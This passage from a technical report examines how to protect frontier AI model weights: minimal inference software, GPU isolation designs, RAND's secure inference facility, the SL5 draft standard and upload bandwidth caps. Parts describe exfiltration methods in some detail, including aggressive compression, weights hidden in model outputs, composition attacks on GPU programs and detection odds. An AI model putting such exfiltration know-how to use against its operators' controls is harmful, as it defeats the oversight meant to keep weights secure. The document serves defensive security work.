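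Having a single supplier also doesn't guarantee a small codebase. PCC still has a kernel, a GPU driver and firmware, and without published sizes, their total can't be compared with that of a minimal Linux guest. The clearest reductions are in what the software lets people do, and other companies can copy many of them. Apple reproduced much of the design on Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware.

*OpenPcc* criticises Apple's arrangement because the company that runs the service also vouches for the hardware, so a user who distrusts Apple has no independent party to rely on. The paper's text makes the same criticism of Google, though its comparison table rates Google as fully separating the two roles. Apple requires at least two independent roots of trust in Google Cloud for components that could leak user data. An extra supplier can therefore make attestation harder to forge, though its drivers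 and firmware also add code that must be trusted.

Having one company in every role is less of a problem for weight security if that company also owns the model. Apple has no reason to steal its own weights, and it can fix a flaw without waiting for another supplier. Its main risk is an insider, or an outsider with an insider's access, who can approve software for the nodes.

Few other AI developers could copy Apple's single-supplier design, since they would need their own chips and operating system. The *OpenPcc* prototype offers similar protections on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and it adds less than 10% to the time the GPU takes to process a request. But it runs vLLM in a CVM, so its TCB still includes the NVIDIA driver, PyTorch and vLLM's other dependencies.

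## Small inference programs and designs that do not trust the GPU driver

Apple's node still contains a kernel, a GPU driver and inference software of unpublished size. Open-source programmers have shown how small the inference software can be, and one project is replacing the driver as well. Researchers have designed systems that keep the driver but take it out of the trusted computing base (TCB).

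### Running Llama 2 with one file of C

Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, first published in July 2023, runs Meta's Llama 2 models on an ordinary CPU. Karpathy describes the inference code as a single file, giving its length as 700 lines in one part of the document and 500 in another. The file has 973 lines in a user's copy of the project on Hugging Face, *Upload 32 files*, so it probably grew after Karpathy wrote the description. The project last changed in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

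The file can be this short because a language model repeats a few operations. For each token, the program does the following:

1. It looks up the list of numbers that represents the token.
2. In each layer, it multiplies this list by several weight matrices, compares the result with stored results for earlier tokens, and combines them. This is the attention calculation.
3. In the same layer, it passes the outcome through three more matrices.
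4. After the last layer, it multiplies by one final matrix to get a score for every possible next token, and picks one.

The rest of the file loads the weights, converts between text and tokens, and reads the user's commands. Llama 3 405B uses nearly the same operations with much larger matrices, and another programmer has adapted the code to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Model | Machine | Speed |
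|---|---|---|
| 15 million parameters | MacBook Air | About 110 tokens per second |
| Llama 2 7B, 32 bits | MacBook Air | About 30 seconds per token |
| Llama 2 7B, 32 bits | Server, 64 threads | 4.6 tokens per second |
| Llama 2 7B, 8 bits | Server, 64 threads | 14 tokens per second |

These are Karpathy's own timings. The 8-bit version is a separate file of 1,092 lines. If its time per token grew in proportion to model size, Llama 3 405B would take about four seconds per token, and a 500-token answer for one user would take over half an hour. Karpathy warned that models of 13 billion parameters or more didn't work because of an integer overflow in the code that calculates memory addresses.

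llama2.c is therefore evidence about how much code the mathematics needs, not a practical way to serve a large model. It needs no Python or GPU driver while it runs, only the C and math libraries and an operating system. A compiler has to build it, and a 567-line Python script with its own dependencies has to convert Meta's weights first. A developer who used llama2.c would still have to trust that script, though on another machine. The program also has no code to decrypt weights, so something else on the node would have to do that.

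### Small serving programs for GPUs

nano-vLLM runs models on a GPU with about 1,200 lines of Python, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Nano-vLLM*, a copy of the project's description. It can split matrices among GPUs, reuse results for prompts that begin with the same text, and record CUDA graphs. It has no web interface, because it processes batches of prompts that a program supplies in advance. In its author's test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a laptop GPU, nano-vLLM produced 1,434 tokens per second and vLLM produced 1,362.

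A 5% lead with such a small model is weak evidence about a large service. LMSYS ran a more realistic test of Mini-SGLang, a 5,000-line version of SGLang by the same developers. It replayed 1,000 requests from a record of real use, with a 32-billion-parameter model running on four H200s. Mini-SGLang's throughput and response times were nearly identical to SGLang's, though SGLang has about 60 times as much Python. Mini-SGLang also beat nano-vLLM on a single H200. LMSYS attributes this to Mini-SGLang preparing the next batch on the CPU while the GPU works on the current one.

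The comparison with SGLang didn't test the reuse of earlier prompts, which LMSYS turned off in both programs. It also didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, images or multiple servers. A frontier developer would need some of these features. But even if adding them made Mini-SGLang ten times larger, it would have 50,000 lines, a sixth of SGLang's count. This result is likely to carry over to a company that serves a single frontier model.

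The software these small programs depend on is harder to shrink. nano-vLLM needs PyTorch, which by Debian's latest count has about 2,000 times as many lines as nano-vLLM's own code. Mini-SGLang also uses FlashAttention and FlashInfer. Like PyTorch's compiler, it creates some GPU programs at run time, and a hash of its files wouldn't cover those.

| Software it needs | llama2.c on a CPU | nano-vLLM or Mini-SGLang on an NVIDIA GPU | tinygrad with its own AMD driver |
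|---|---|---|---|
| The program itself | 973 lines of C | About 1,200 or 5,000 lines of Python | 18,935 lines |
| Python | Only to convert weights | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch | Only to convert weights | Yes | No |
| Compiler | To build the program | Also while it runs | While it runs |
| GPU maker's driver | No | Yes | No |
| GPU firmware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operating-system kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

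Training also works without PyTorch, at least for small models. Karpathy's llm.c trains models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 series in C and CUDA. According to its GitHub description, llm.c avoids the need for 245 MB of PyTorch and 107 MB of Python, and is about 7% faster than a test version of PyTorch. But it still needs CUDA and NVIDIA's driver.

### tinygrad and its own GPU drivers

tinygrad is an attempt to replace those lower layers too. Its founder, geohot (2025), in *Five years of tinygrad*, counted 18,935 lines in December 2025, excluding tests. The project has a front end for writing models, a compiler, and drivers for several kinds of GPU. At the time, it still relied on LLVM, a very large open-source compiler, to produce machine code for AMD GPUs. The team had just begun to remove LLVM and expected to finish with about 20,000 lines and no dependency except Python.

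According to geohot, the usual software for serving language models is about 1,000 times larger than tinygrad. By published counts, PyTorch, SGLang's Python code and NVIDIA's open kernel modules together have about 3.8 million lines, or only 200 times as many as tinygrad, but that total leaves out NVIDIA's closed libraries and the compilers. The figure for tinygrad may also be incomplete, because geohot doesn't say whether it includes generated lists of hardware registers, which make up much of AMD's own driver.

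tinygrad's AMD driver runs inside an ordinary program, with AMD's kernel module unloaded. tinygrad's *AM Driver* explains how little it has to manage:

- It uses one queue for computation and one for copying data.
- It sends work straight to the GPU's compute unit controller and bypasses AMD's scheduling firmware.
- It keeps one set of memory tables, with no separation between users.

All the GPUs share an address space of up to 512 GB, which would fit the 8-bit version of Llama 3 405B but not the 16-bit version. For fast copying between GPUs, the documentation also suggests a system without an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. A node without one would have to trust every device that can access memory directly.

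The driver still needs the GPU's firmware, which it reloads in a full reset. NVIDIA's GPUs also depend on firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)*, written for the Nova driver, most of the GPU is unusable until firmware from the card's own memory chip has finished running. Any other driver would presumably have to wait for it too. Some operating-system code is also still needed. On a Mac, for example, users have to install a driver extension before tinygrad can operate an external AMD or NVIDIA GPU, according to tinygrad's *TinyGPU*.

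tinygrad's hardware support is a bigger obstacle for a large service. tinygrad's *Runtimes* lists two generations of NVIDIA GPU, Ampere and Ada, but not the H100 or the Blackwell models. The AMD driver's documentation names only the RDNA3 and RDNA4 generations, which AMD makes mainly for graphics cards. geohot claims that tinygrad is faster than PyTorch on many workloads but gives no figures. The company has a contract with AMD to train a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on MI350X data center GPUs for MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests. A result there would be much better evidence.

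Writing a basic GPU driver has become easier. Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python* reports that in March 2026 an AMD vice president, inspired by tinygrad, used AI to write one in Python without opening an editor. The driver can reserve memory, create command queues and start GPU programs. The vice president wanted it for stress tests, which can use a far less reliable driver than a service can.

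A small driver can still make weights less secure if it lacks the security features of the one it replaces. If a replacement for NVIDIA's driver did not support confidential mode, the operator would have to turn that mode off and trust the host's software again. On a rented server, turning it off would probably reduce security more than removing a million lines of driver code would improve it.

### Honeycomb and the checking of GPU programs

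A developer could also keep the large driver and have a smaller program check what it does. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, did this for an AMD graphics card, the RX 6900 XT. Their system has three main parts:

- A *validator* reads the machine code of each GPU program before it runs, and rejects the program if it could access memory it shouldn't.
- A monitor inside the application's confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts only validated programs and encrypts data on its way to the GPU.
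- A second monitor runs underneath the GPU driver, which has a separate virtual machine. It blocks driver commands that would, for example, give one application access to another's memory.

Suppose a GPU program fills part of memory with a single value, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Thread *t* of block *b* writes 4 bytes at the address

start + 4 × (256*b* + *t*).

The largest possible *b* is 127 and the largest *t* is 255, so the last write begins 131,068 bytes after the start, and the program can never write beyond the first 131,072 bytes. The validator approves the program on the condition that this range lies entirely in the application's private memory, and the monitor checks the starting address at each launch. Because the validator works on machine code, a faulty or malicious compiler can't get an unsafe program past it.

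This method can't predict an address that the program reads from memory, as when one table gives positions in another. In such cases, a developer has to add a check to the GPU program.

| Part | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Validator | 12,299 |
| Monitor in the application's virtual machine | 9,839 |
| Monitor and virtual machine for the driver | 9,376 |
| Runtime library for the Rust language | 50,864 |
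| Total | 82,378 |

Mai and colleagues print the total as 82,738, apparently with two digits swapped. They compare it with about 1.5 million lines for Linux 5.17, 18 times as many. The Linux figure includes only the 607,689 lines of AMD's driver that this graphics card needs. It excludes another 397,151 lines in ROCm, AMD's software for running programs on its GPUs, although Honeycomb also removes those lines from the code that must be trusted.

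Honeycomb slowed inference by 2% on BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, and didn't slow the fine-tuning of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Most of the work in both was matrix multiplication, whose memory accesses are easy to predict. Honeycomb slowed an image-processing program by 27%. The team also found five bugs in AMD's driver while modelling how it starts the GPU, and AMD's developers fixed them.

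Honeycomb depends on several assumptions:

- The GPU's firmware is trustworthy. The GPU checks its signature, but nobody checks what it does.
- An attacker can't read the GPU's own memory chips.
- The CVM has a protected connection to the GPU.
- Timing and power use reveal nothing important.

The prototype was also incomplete, because the team couldn't yet turn on memory encryption for the driver's virtual machine.

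The count of 82,378 lines is too low for a TCB that must keep weights secret. It covers the code that keeps applications apart, but the application handles the weights before they reach the GPU. The TCB would therefore also include PyTorch or a serving program, as well as the guest's Linux kernel if the kernel can read the application's memory.

Large language models also spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, so the slowdown might be low for them too. But modern serving programs look up the location of cached results in a table, and mixture-of-experts models choose which weights to use for each token. Both involve the indirect accesses that Honeycomb can't predict, so they would need extra checks. A version for NVIDIA GPUs would also have to decode machine code that NVIDIA documents only partly, and no one has tested the design on several connected GPUs.

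### Ascend-CC and an accelerator that doesn't trust the host

Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's AI accelerators, does not trust the CPU or any of its software. Only the accelerator decrypts the model, as in the single-enclave arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Ascend-CC also blocks the host from accessing the memory that holds the model, and it verifies the tasks that the host submits.

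For weights, this is a larger reduction than Honeycomb's. However, the accelerator's firmware has to do more, including managing keys and checking programs, so the developer depends more on the chip's maker. In principle, the approach suits a frontier model, because the serving program only needs to direct the computation. If the model were spread over many accelerators, each would also have to verify the others before exchanging data with them.

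### A design for small devices

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in trusted code, from 34,865 lines to 1,523. The system protects models on microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and appliances. These chips have a *Secure World* for keys and sensitive code and a *Normal World* for everything else. Earlier designs put the inference code in the Secure World, where a flaw in it could expose the device's other secrets.

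VECODI runs the inference code in the Normal World but protects it from the other software there:

1. Code in the Secure World checks a hash of the inference program, decrypts the private weights and blocks the Normal World from the memory that holds them.
2. When a user with permission requests an answer, it turns off interrupts, so that no other program can run, and opens that memory to the inference program.
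3. The inference program computes the answer.
4. The Secure World code erases the program's working data, blocks the memory again and turns interrupts back on.

Kiri and colleagues tested this with an image model of about 76 KB, encrypting only the last three layers, which make up half of the model. Protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a calculation that took 1.16 seconds. Attempts to read the protected memory, replay an old request and exceed the permitted number of answers all failed.

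The figure of 1,523 lines covers only the Secure World. The inference program still reads the decrypted weights, and the paper assumes that the model's owner has written it so that it doesn't leak them. The program is therefore a direct handler and belongs in the TCB. Including it would bring the trusted code to about 36,000 lines, slightly more than before. VECODI does reduce the damage from a flaw in the inference program, because such a flaw can expose the model but not the device's other keys.

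The mechanism doesn't carry over to a GPU server because it relies on a single-core processor that can stop all other software while it computes an answer. A server has dozens of cores and handles many requests at once. The limit on the number of answers is more widely useful. It hinders attempts to imitate a model by collecting its outputs, a form of theft that a smaller TCB doesn't prevent.

### Weights built into the chip

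A chip can also have a model's weights built into its wiring, so that no software has to load them. An inference node with such a chip wouldn't need a file loader, a decryption key or checkpoint storage for the weights. Software would still send prompts and collect answers, but if the chip had no command for reading the weights, even an attacker who completely took over the server couldn't copy them directly.

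For this to work, the chip should accept only tokens and return only the model's output. If software could multiply any input by a single matrix, an input with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else would return one row of that matrix. With 16,384 such inputs, an attacker could recover the whole 16,384-by-53,248 Llama 3 matrix from the driver example. Restricting the interface is harder if a model is too large for one chip, because intermediate results then have to travel between chips and might reveal something about the weights to the software that carries them.

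The chip's designers and factory need the weights to make it, so the developer also has to trust their computers and software. Each finished chip is a permanent copy of the weights that nobody can erase remotely, and a thief with a laboratory might read them from the wiring under a microscope.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers chips with fixed weights possible but unlikely to meet AI companies' needs. They require a special manufacturing process. Developers also change their models' structure often and need to move hardware between models as demand shifts. Chips with fixed weights also couldn't be used for reinforcement learning.

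Fixed weights would suit a small model that a company expects to use for years. With a frontier model, the developer would have to order new chips for each release, and couldn't correct dangerous behaviour in existing chips by retraining the model. A small set of adjustable weights in ordinary memory could allow some corrections, but software would have to load and protect them. When the developer retired a model, it would have to collect and destroy every chip.

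## Two blueprints for facilities that hold weights: RAND's secure inference data center and the SL5 draft standard

Small programs and fixed-weight chips change what runs inside a server. Two blueprints from 2026 also change the facility around it, so that even compromised software would have few ways to send weights out. RAND's design covers only inference with finished models, while a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force covers training as well. Both aim for SL5, the level at which a developer should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

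### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a report from August, describes a facility that runs trained models and does nothing else. The design has four main features:

- *Partitions* divide the facility into separate realms, so a break-in in one doesn't automatically reach the others.
- *Data diodes* connect them. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, for example because one end has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver.
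- Formally verified protocols control what passes between realms.
- The software is fixed, and the parts are purpose-built with as few features as possible.

Requests have to enter the facility and answers have to leave it, so one diode isn't enough. A thief inside could send weights out only through the outgoing path, so the code that decides what may leave needs the strongest assurance. Ordinary internet protocols don't work over a diode because they require the receiver to acknowledge what it gets. This is one reason to design new protocols, which can also be small enough to verify.

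RAND would verify the protocols between realms and other critical components, replace general-purpose parts with purpose-built ones, and isolate the rest. RAND's summary of the report gives no code sizes or costs, and it doesn't specify whether RAND would verify, replace or only isolate the GPU driver and firmware. Isolating them would be by far the easiest option with commercial GPUs, because much of that code is closed-source.

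*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, an earlier presentation by Comer and Young (2026), shows how designers can arrive at such a facility. Comer and Young started from the losses they wanted to prevent rather than from a list of known attacks. They listed the steps a data center performs, removed every step and feature it could do without, defined what each remaining controller must do, and then repeated the process. Their final design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. Comer works at RAND, and these choices closely match the August design, although that design allows limited connectivity.

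Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, trimming vLLM or the Linux kernel would not be enough for SL5. But this is the designers' judgment, and their slides contain no measurements to support it.

The design gives up a lot of convenience, and the presentation assumes users who can tolerate delays and interruptions. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for many other uses. Intermittent service would make emergency response difficult, so the August design may respond faster than the one in the slides.

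In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable, but it now argues that developers could build a secure inference data center with proven technologies. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the claim is still about feasibility rather than a working facility.

### How much of it could be verified

*Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (Society Speaks, 2026) describes another RAND study, from June 2026, on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. The proofs completed so far suggest that this depends on the component. A protocol for passing short messages between realms is a realistic target, since it can be small and researchers have already proved security properties of Signal's messaging software. Verifying a full Linux kernel is unrealistic, and none of the proof projects described earlier covered code that runs on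 a GPU.

RAND's choice to verify the boundaries and isolate the interior fits this evidence. The proofs would therefore cover the paths by which weights could leave, but not most of the software that reads them.

### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. It wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the group also plans to build prototypes of new security measures for whole clusters.

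Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help.

The draft describes two nested zones. The outer zone, the *SL5 Network*, has no connection to any external network. It can link several sites, but traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. It contains *Weight Enclaves*, isolated zones for every system that needs direct access to the protected weights. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single site. These enclaves are parts of a network, not the processor enclaves of confidential computing.

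Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, take place in Weight Enclaves. Only software on an approved list can run there, and developers must test and sign all code before it enters. The draft bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result and types another.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why one layer of a model produces invalid numbers. Today they could attach a debugger to the training process. Under the draft, they would write a script outside the Weight Enclave, perhaps try it on a less sensitive model, submit it for testing and signing, and receive a small set of results. They would have to repeat the process for any follow-up question that needed different code.

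Researchers have more freedom in the rest of the SL5 Network. AI models can write and run experiments there without full human review, in confined environments with few privileges. Those experiments can't read the protected weights directly.

The draft calls for "only minimal necessary software" in Weight Enclaves but doesn't limit lines of code or list permitted packages. A company could test and sign a complete PyTorch container and call it necessary. The draft therefore does more to control who can change the trusted software than to reduce how much there is. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so later versions may be more specific. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) called for radically simpler systems and described a simplified training stack as an open research problem, which the draft doesn't solve.

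### The supplier inventory

The draft requires an inventory of direct suppliers, with an identifier for each purchase, the products supplied, the systems that use them and how critical they are. Companies must also pass security requirements on to relevant subcontractors and look into suppliers further up the chain. If a supplier poses an unacceptable risk, the draft calls for custom development of the component and for keeping its source code, build scripts and tests.

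This inventory is much coarser than a software bill of materials (SBOM). A single entry for NVIDIA could cover the GPU, its firmware, the driver and the math libraries. The inventory is also poorly suited to free software, because there is no purchase contract for PyTorch or the hundreds of packages around it. An operator would need the inventory to judge the companies and an SBOM to find the code.

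### What the draft demands of accelerators

The draft's most ambitious technical demands concern the accelerators.

| Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | The host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Taps on cables and switches |
| A signature check on all code, including individual GPU programs | Programs that a compromised host tries to add |
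| Attestation and mutual authentication without the host's help | A host that impersonates an approved accelerator |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Physical probing of chips and memory |

Together, these would remove almost all CPU software from the trusted computing base (TCB) for secrecy, in both training and inference. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host's access to accelerator memory before decrypting anything. It would then encrypt the results before giving the host access to them.

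Current products fall short of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on an enclave in the CPU, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The rack-wide encryption that VentureBeat describes for NVIDIA's newer Rubin system appears to meet the requirement for encrypted links, but that is only one of the requirements. Chip designers have to add such features before production begins, so AI companies have to ask for them before then.

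Checking signatures also doesn't prevent what the draft calls *composition attacks*. One approved GPU program might copy a matrix into a buffer, and another might send a buffer to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could run one after the other to export weights. The accelerator's firmware could reject unapproved sequences, as in Huawei's Ascend-CC research design. Or developers could combine many operations into a few large GPU programs and verify that neither the programs nor their combinations leak data.

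Both remedies suit inference better than training, because an inference server repeats nearly the same operations for every token. Training code changes more often, and PyTorch's compiler creates GPU programs while a job runs. A developer would have to create and sign those programs in advance, or do without the compiler. The draft leaves open whether these controls are practical for training and interpretability research.

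### How long 810 GB takes to leave

The draft also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, and hardware enforces the limit. The idea relies on a model's weights being much larger than the answers people need from it. The draft doesn't set a number, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

A cap of 1 megabit per second lets out at most 10.8 GB a day, so a thief using the entire connection would still need 75 days to take the 810 GB of Llama 3 405B. The table shows how this time changes with the cap and the size of the file.

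| What leaves | Size | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 0.1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 16 bits | 810 GB | 7.5 days | 75 days | 2.1 years |
| Llama 3 405B, 8 bits | 405 GB | 3.8 days | 38 days | 1 year |
| Llama 3 70B, 16 bits | 140 GB | 31 hours | 13 days | 130 days |
| Llama 3 405B, compressed 16 times | 51 GB | 11 hours | 4.7 days | 47 days |
| Llama 3 405B, compressed 100 times | 8.1 GB | 1.8 hours | 18 hours | 7.5 days |

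Compression makes the largest difference. A thief can compress weights more than an inference server can, because the server has to use them quickly, while the thief can spend time and money repairing them after the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They grouped similar weights, replaced each group with an entry from a shared table, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. Then they repaired the model by training it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only 1.6%.

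Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Their figures of 100-fold and more are much less certain. They base their estimate of 160-fold for Llama 3 70B on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on the performance of a repaired model. The last row of the table is therefore a warning about compression that has not been demonstrated.

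A thief also has to remain undetected. If defenders have a 2% chance of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes 75 days has a 22% chance of going unnoticed, while one that takes 4.7 days has a 91% chance. A cap that looks safe for the original file may therefore be far too high for a compressed one.

### How many answers fit under the cap

A low cap also restricts legitimate use. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or around 30 KB. A cap of 1 megabit per second could serve about 360,000 such users if their requests were spread evenly over the day. Images, audio and video would reduce that number sharply.

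Defenders can compress too, and text compresses better than weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post that worked out the idea in detail, proposes putting a weaker, less sensitive model on both sides of the boundary:

1. An outer data center receives a question and passes it to an inner one that holds the valuable model.
2. The inner data center generates the answer and encodes only how it differs from what the weaker model would predict. Words that the weaker model expects take up almost no space.
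3. The outer data center uses its own copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the answer and sends it to the user.

Redwood Research thought hundredfold compression was plausible but was very unsure. If it worked, the same 360,000 users would need only 0.01 megabits per second, and copying out the weights at that rate would take 470 days even if they were compressed 16-fold. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests going further for the most capable models. They would only answer questions from a weaker model, within a strict limit on bits, and the weaker model would then write the full reply.

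The draft describes simpler ways to save bandwidth. Operators can remove a model's written reasoning from its answers, summarise results before sending them out, or move systems that need a lot of data into the Weight Enclave. A capable model inside could also send a short experiment plan to a weaker model outside, which would carry it out.

Training that spans several sites is harder to fit under a cap because the sites normally exchange gradients at every step. One set of gradients for Llama 3 405B, at Meta's 4 bytes per parameter, is 1.62 TB and would take 150 days to send at 1 megabit per second. The draft requires couriers with encrypted drives for transfers above the limit, and mentions a daily exchange by drive as a speculative option for reinforcement learning. It also says that training across sites may turn out to be infeasible.

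### Does a cap make the size of the TCB matter less?

The TCB includes millions of lines of code if it must stop software from reading the weights without permission. If it only has to keep the weights from leaving quickly over the network, it shrinks to the rate limiter, the wiring around it and the physical barrier. An attacker who controlled the kernel, PyTorch and the GPU driver still couldn't send data out faster than the rate limiter allows.

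This is the best argument against spending years on a smaller software stack. A rate limiter does a simple job, so engineers could build several independent ones from different parts. Redwood Research's proposal recommends multiple separate monitoring systems and a cable that physically can't carry more than the permitted rate. But it gives only a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force attackers to get past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence.

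One weakness is that an attacker can still steal the weights slowly under a rate limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers leaks in which compromised software hides small pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. An operator can check whether the model would plausibly have given each answer, allow only one outgoing message per request, and verify users' identities.

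Stealing weights by hiding them in text output is slow. Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days the theft would take as *Mc* / (*ENs*), where *M* is the model's size, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the data each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* the share of the output that can carry hidden data. With 10,000 text accounts and hidden data in 1% of the output, a thief would get 3 MB a day and need 46 years to steal the 51 GB version of Llama 3 405B. The theft would be far faster with video accounts, which is another reason to keep media generation away from a sensitive model.

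Someone could avoid the cap by carrying the weights out, since 810 GB fits on one small drive. The draft requires special clearance and the constant presence of two authorised people in protected areas. It also requires shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. But the draft provides for couriers, who have a legitimate reason to carry weights out of the building.

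The cap doesn't protect against sabotage, because malicious code can damage a model or plant a backdoor without sending anything out. Thiergart argues that rivals will have more reason to sabotage each other as AI automates AI research, and that gradual, hidden damage could set a developer back substantially. The draft treats poisoned training data as malicious code, but says that the best detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The cap also wouldn't stop an attacker from using the model for their own purposes inside the facility.

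Research secrets are small enough to leak out under almost any bandwidth limit. Thiergart notes that an important algorithm can be a couple of lines of code. A bandwidth limit therefore reduces the need for a small TCB only when the sole concern is theft of a large model over a network. All the software inside the facility still matters for protecting integrity and research secrets.

### What AI companies have deployed

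Anthropic announced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It also listed control over the software on employees' devices, formal change management and two-person approval for certain actions. In a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic predicted that rate limits would eventually make it very difficult to steal weights undetected, even after a serious break-in. That was still a goal at the time, and there seems to be no published figure for the cap.

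Anthropic designed these measures to stop non-state attackers, so they don't meet SL5. In the same month, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The SL5 draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

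### What stays frozen and what researchers can change

| | RAND's inference data center | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work with the weights | Inference | Training, fine-tuning, interpretability research and inference |
| Software near the weights | Fixed | Can change after testing and signing |
| Model | Finished before it arrives | Changes throughout training |
| Experimental code | No place for it in the facility | Allowed outside Weight Enclaves |
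| Links to the outside | Limited, with one-way connections | None from the SL5 Network |
| Hardware | Purpose-built | Accelerators with security features that are not all available yet |
| Readiness | Feasible now, according to RAND | Target of 2028 or 2029 |

RAND's design can freeze the software because the facility performs only one task. The SL5 draft has to allow changes to code and weights, so it relies on reviewers to approve them and on the bandwidth cap to limit the damage if the reviewers miss something. Neither blueprint suits a public chatbot, because RAND's design restricts connectivity and the SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible systems.

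A developer could use both kinds of facility, training a model in a Weight Enclave and then taking the finished weights to a fixed-software inference facility on an encrypted drive. Reinforcement learning would stay in the Weight Enclave because it constantly updates the weights. Each new release would need another protected delivery to the inference facility.
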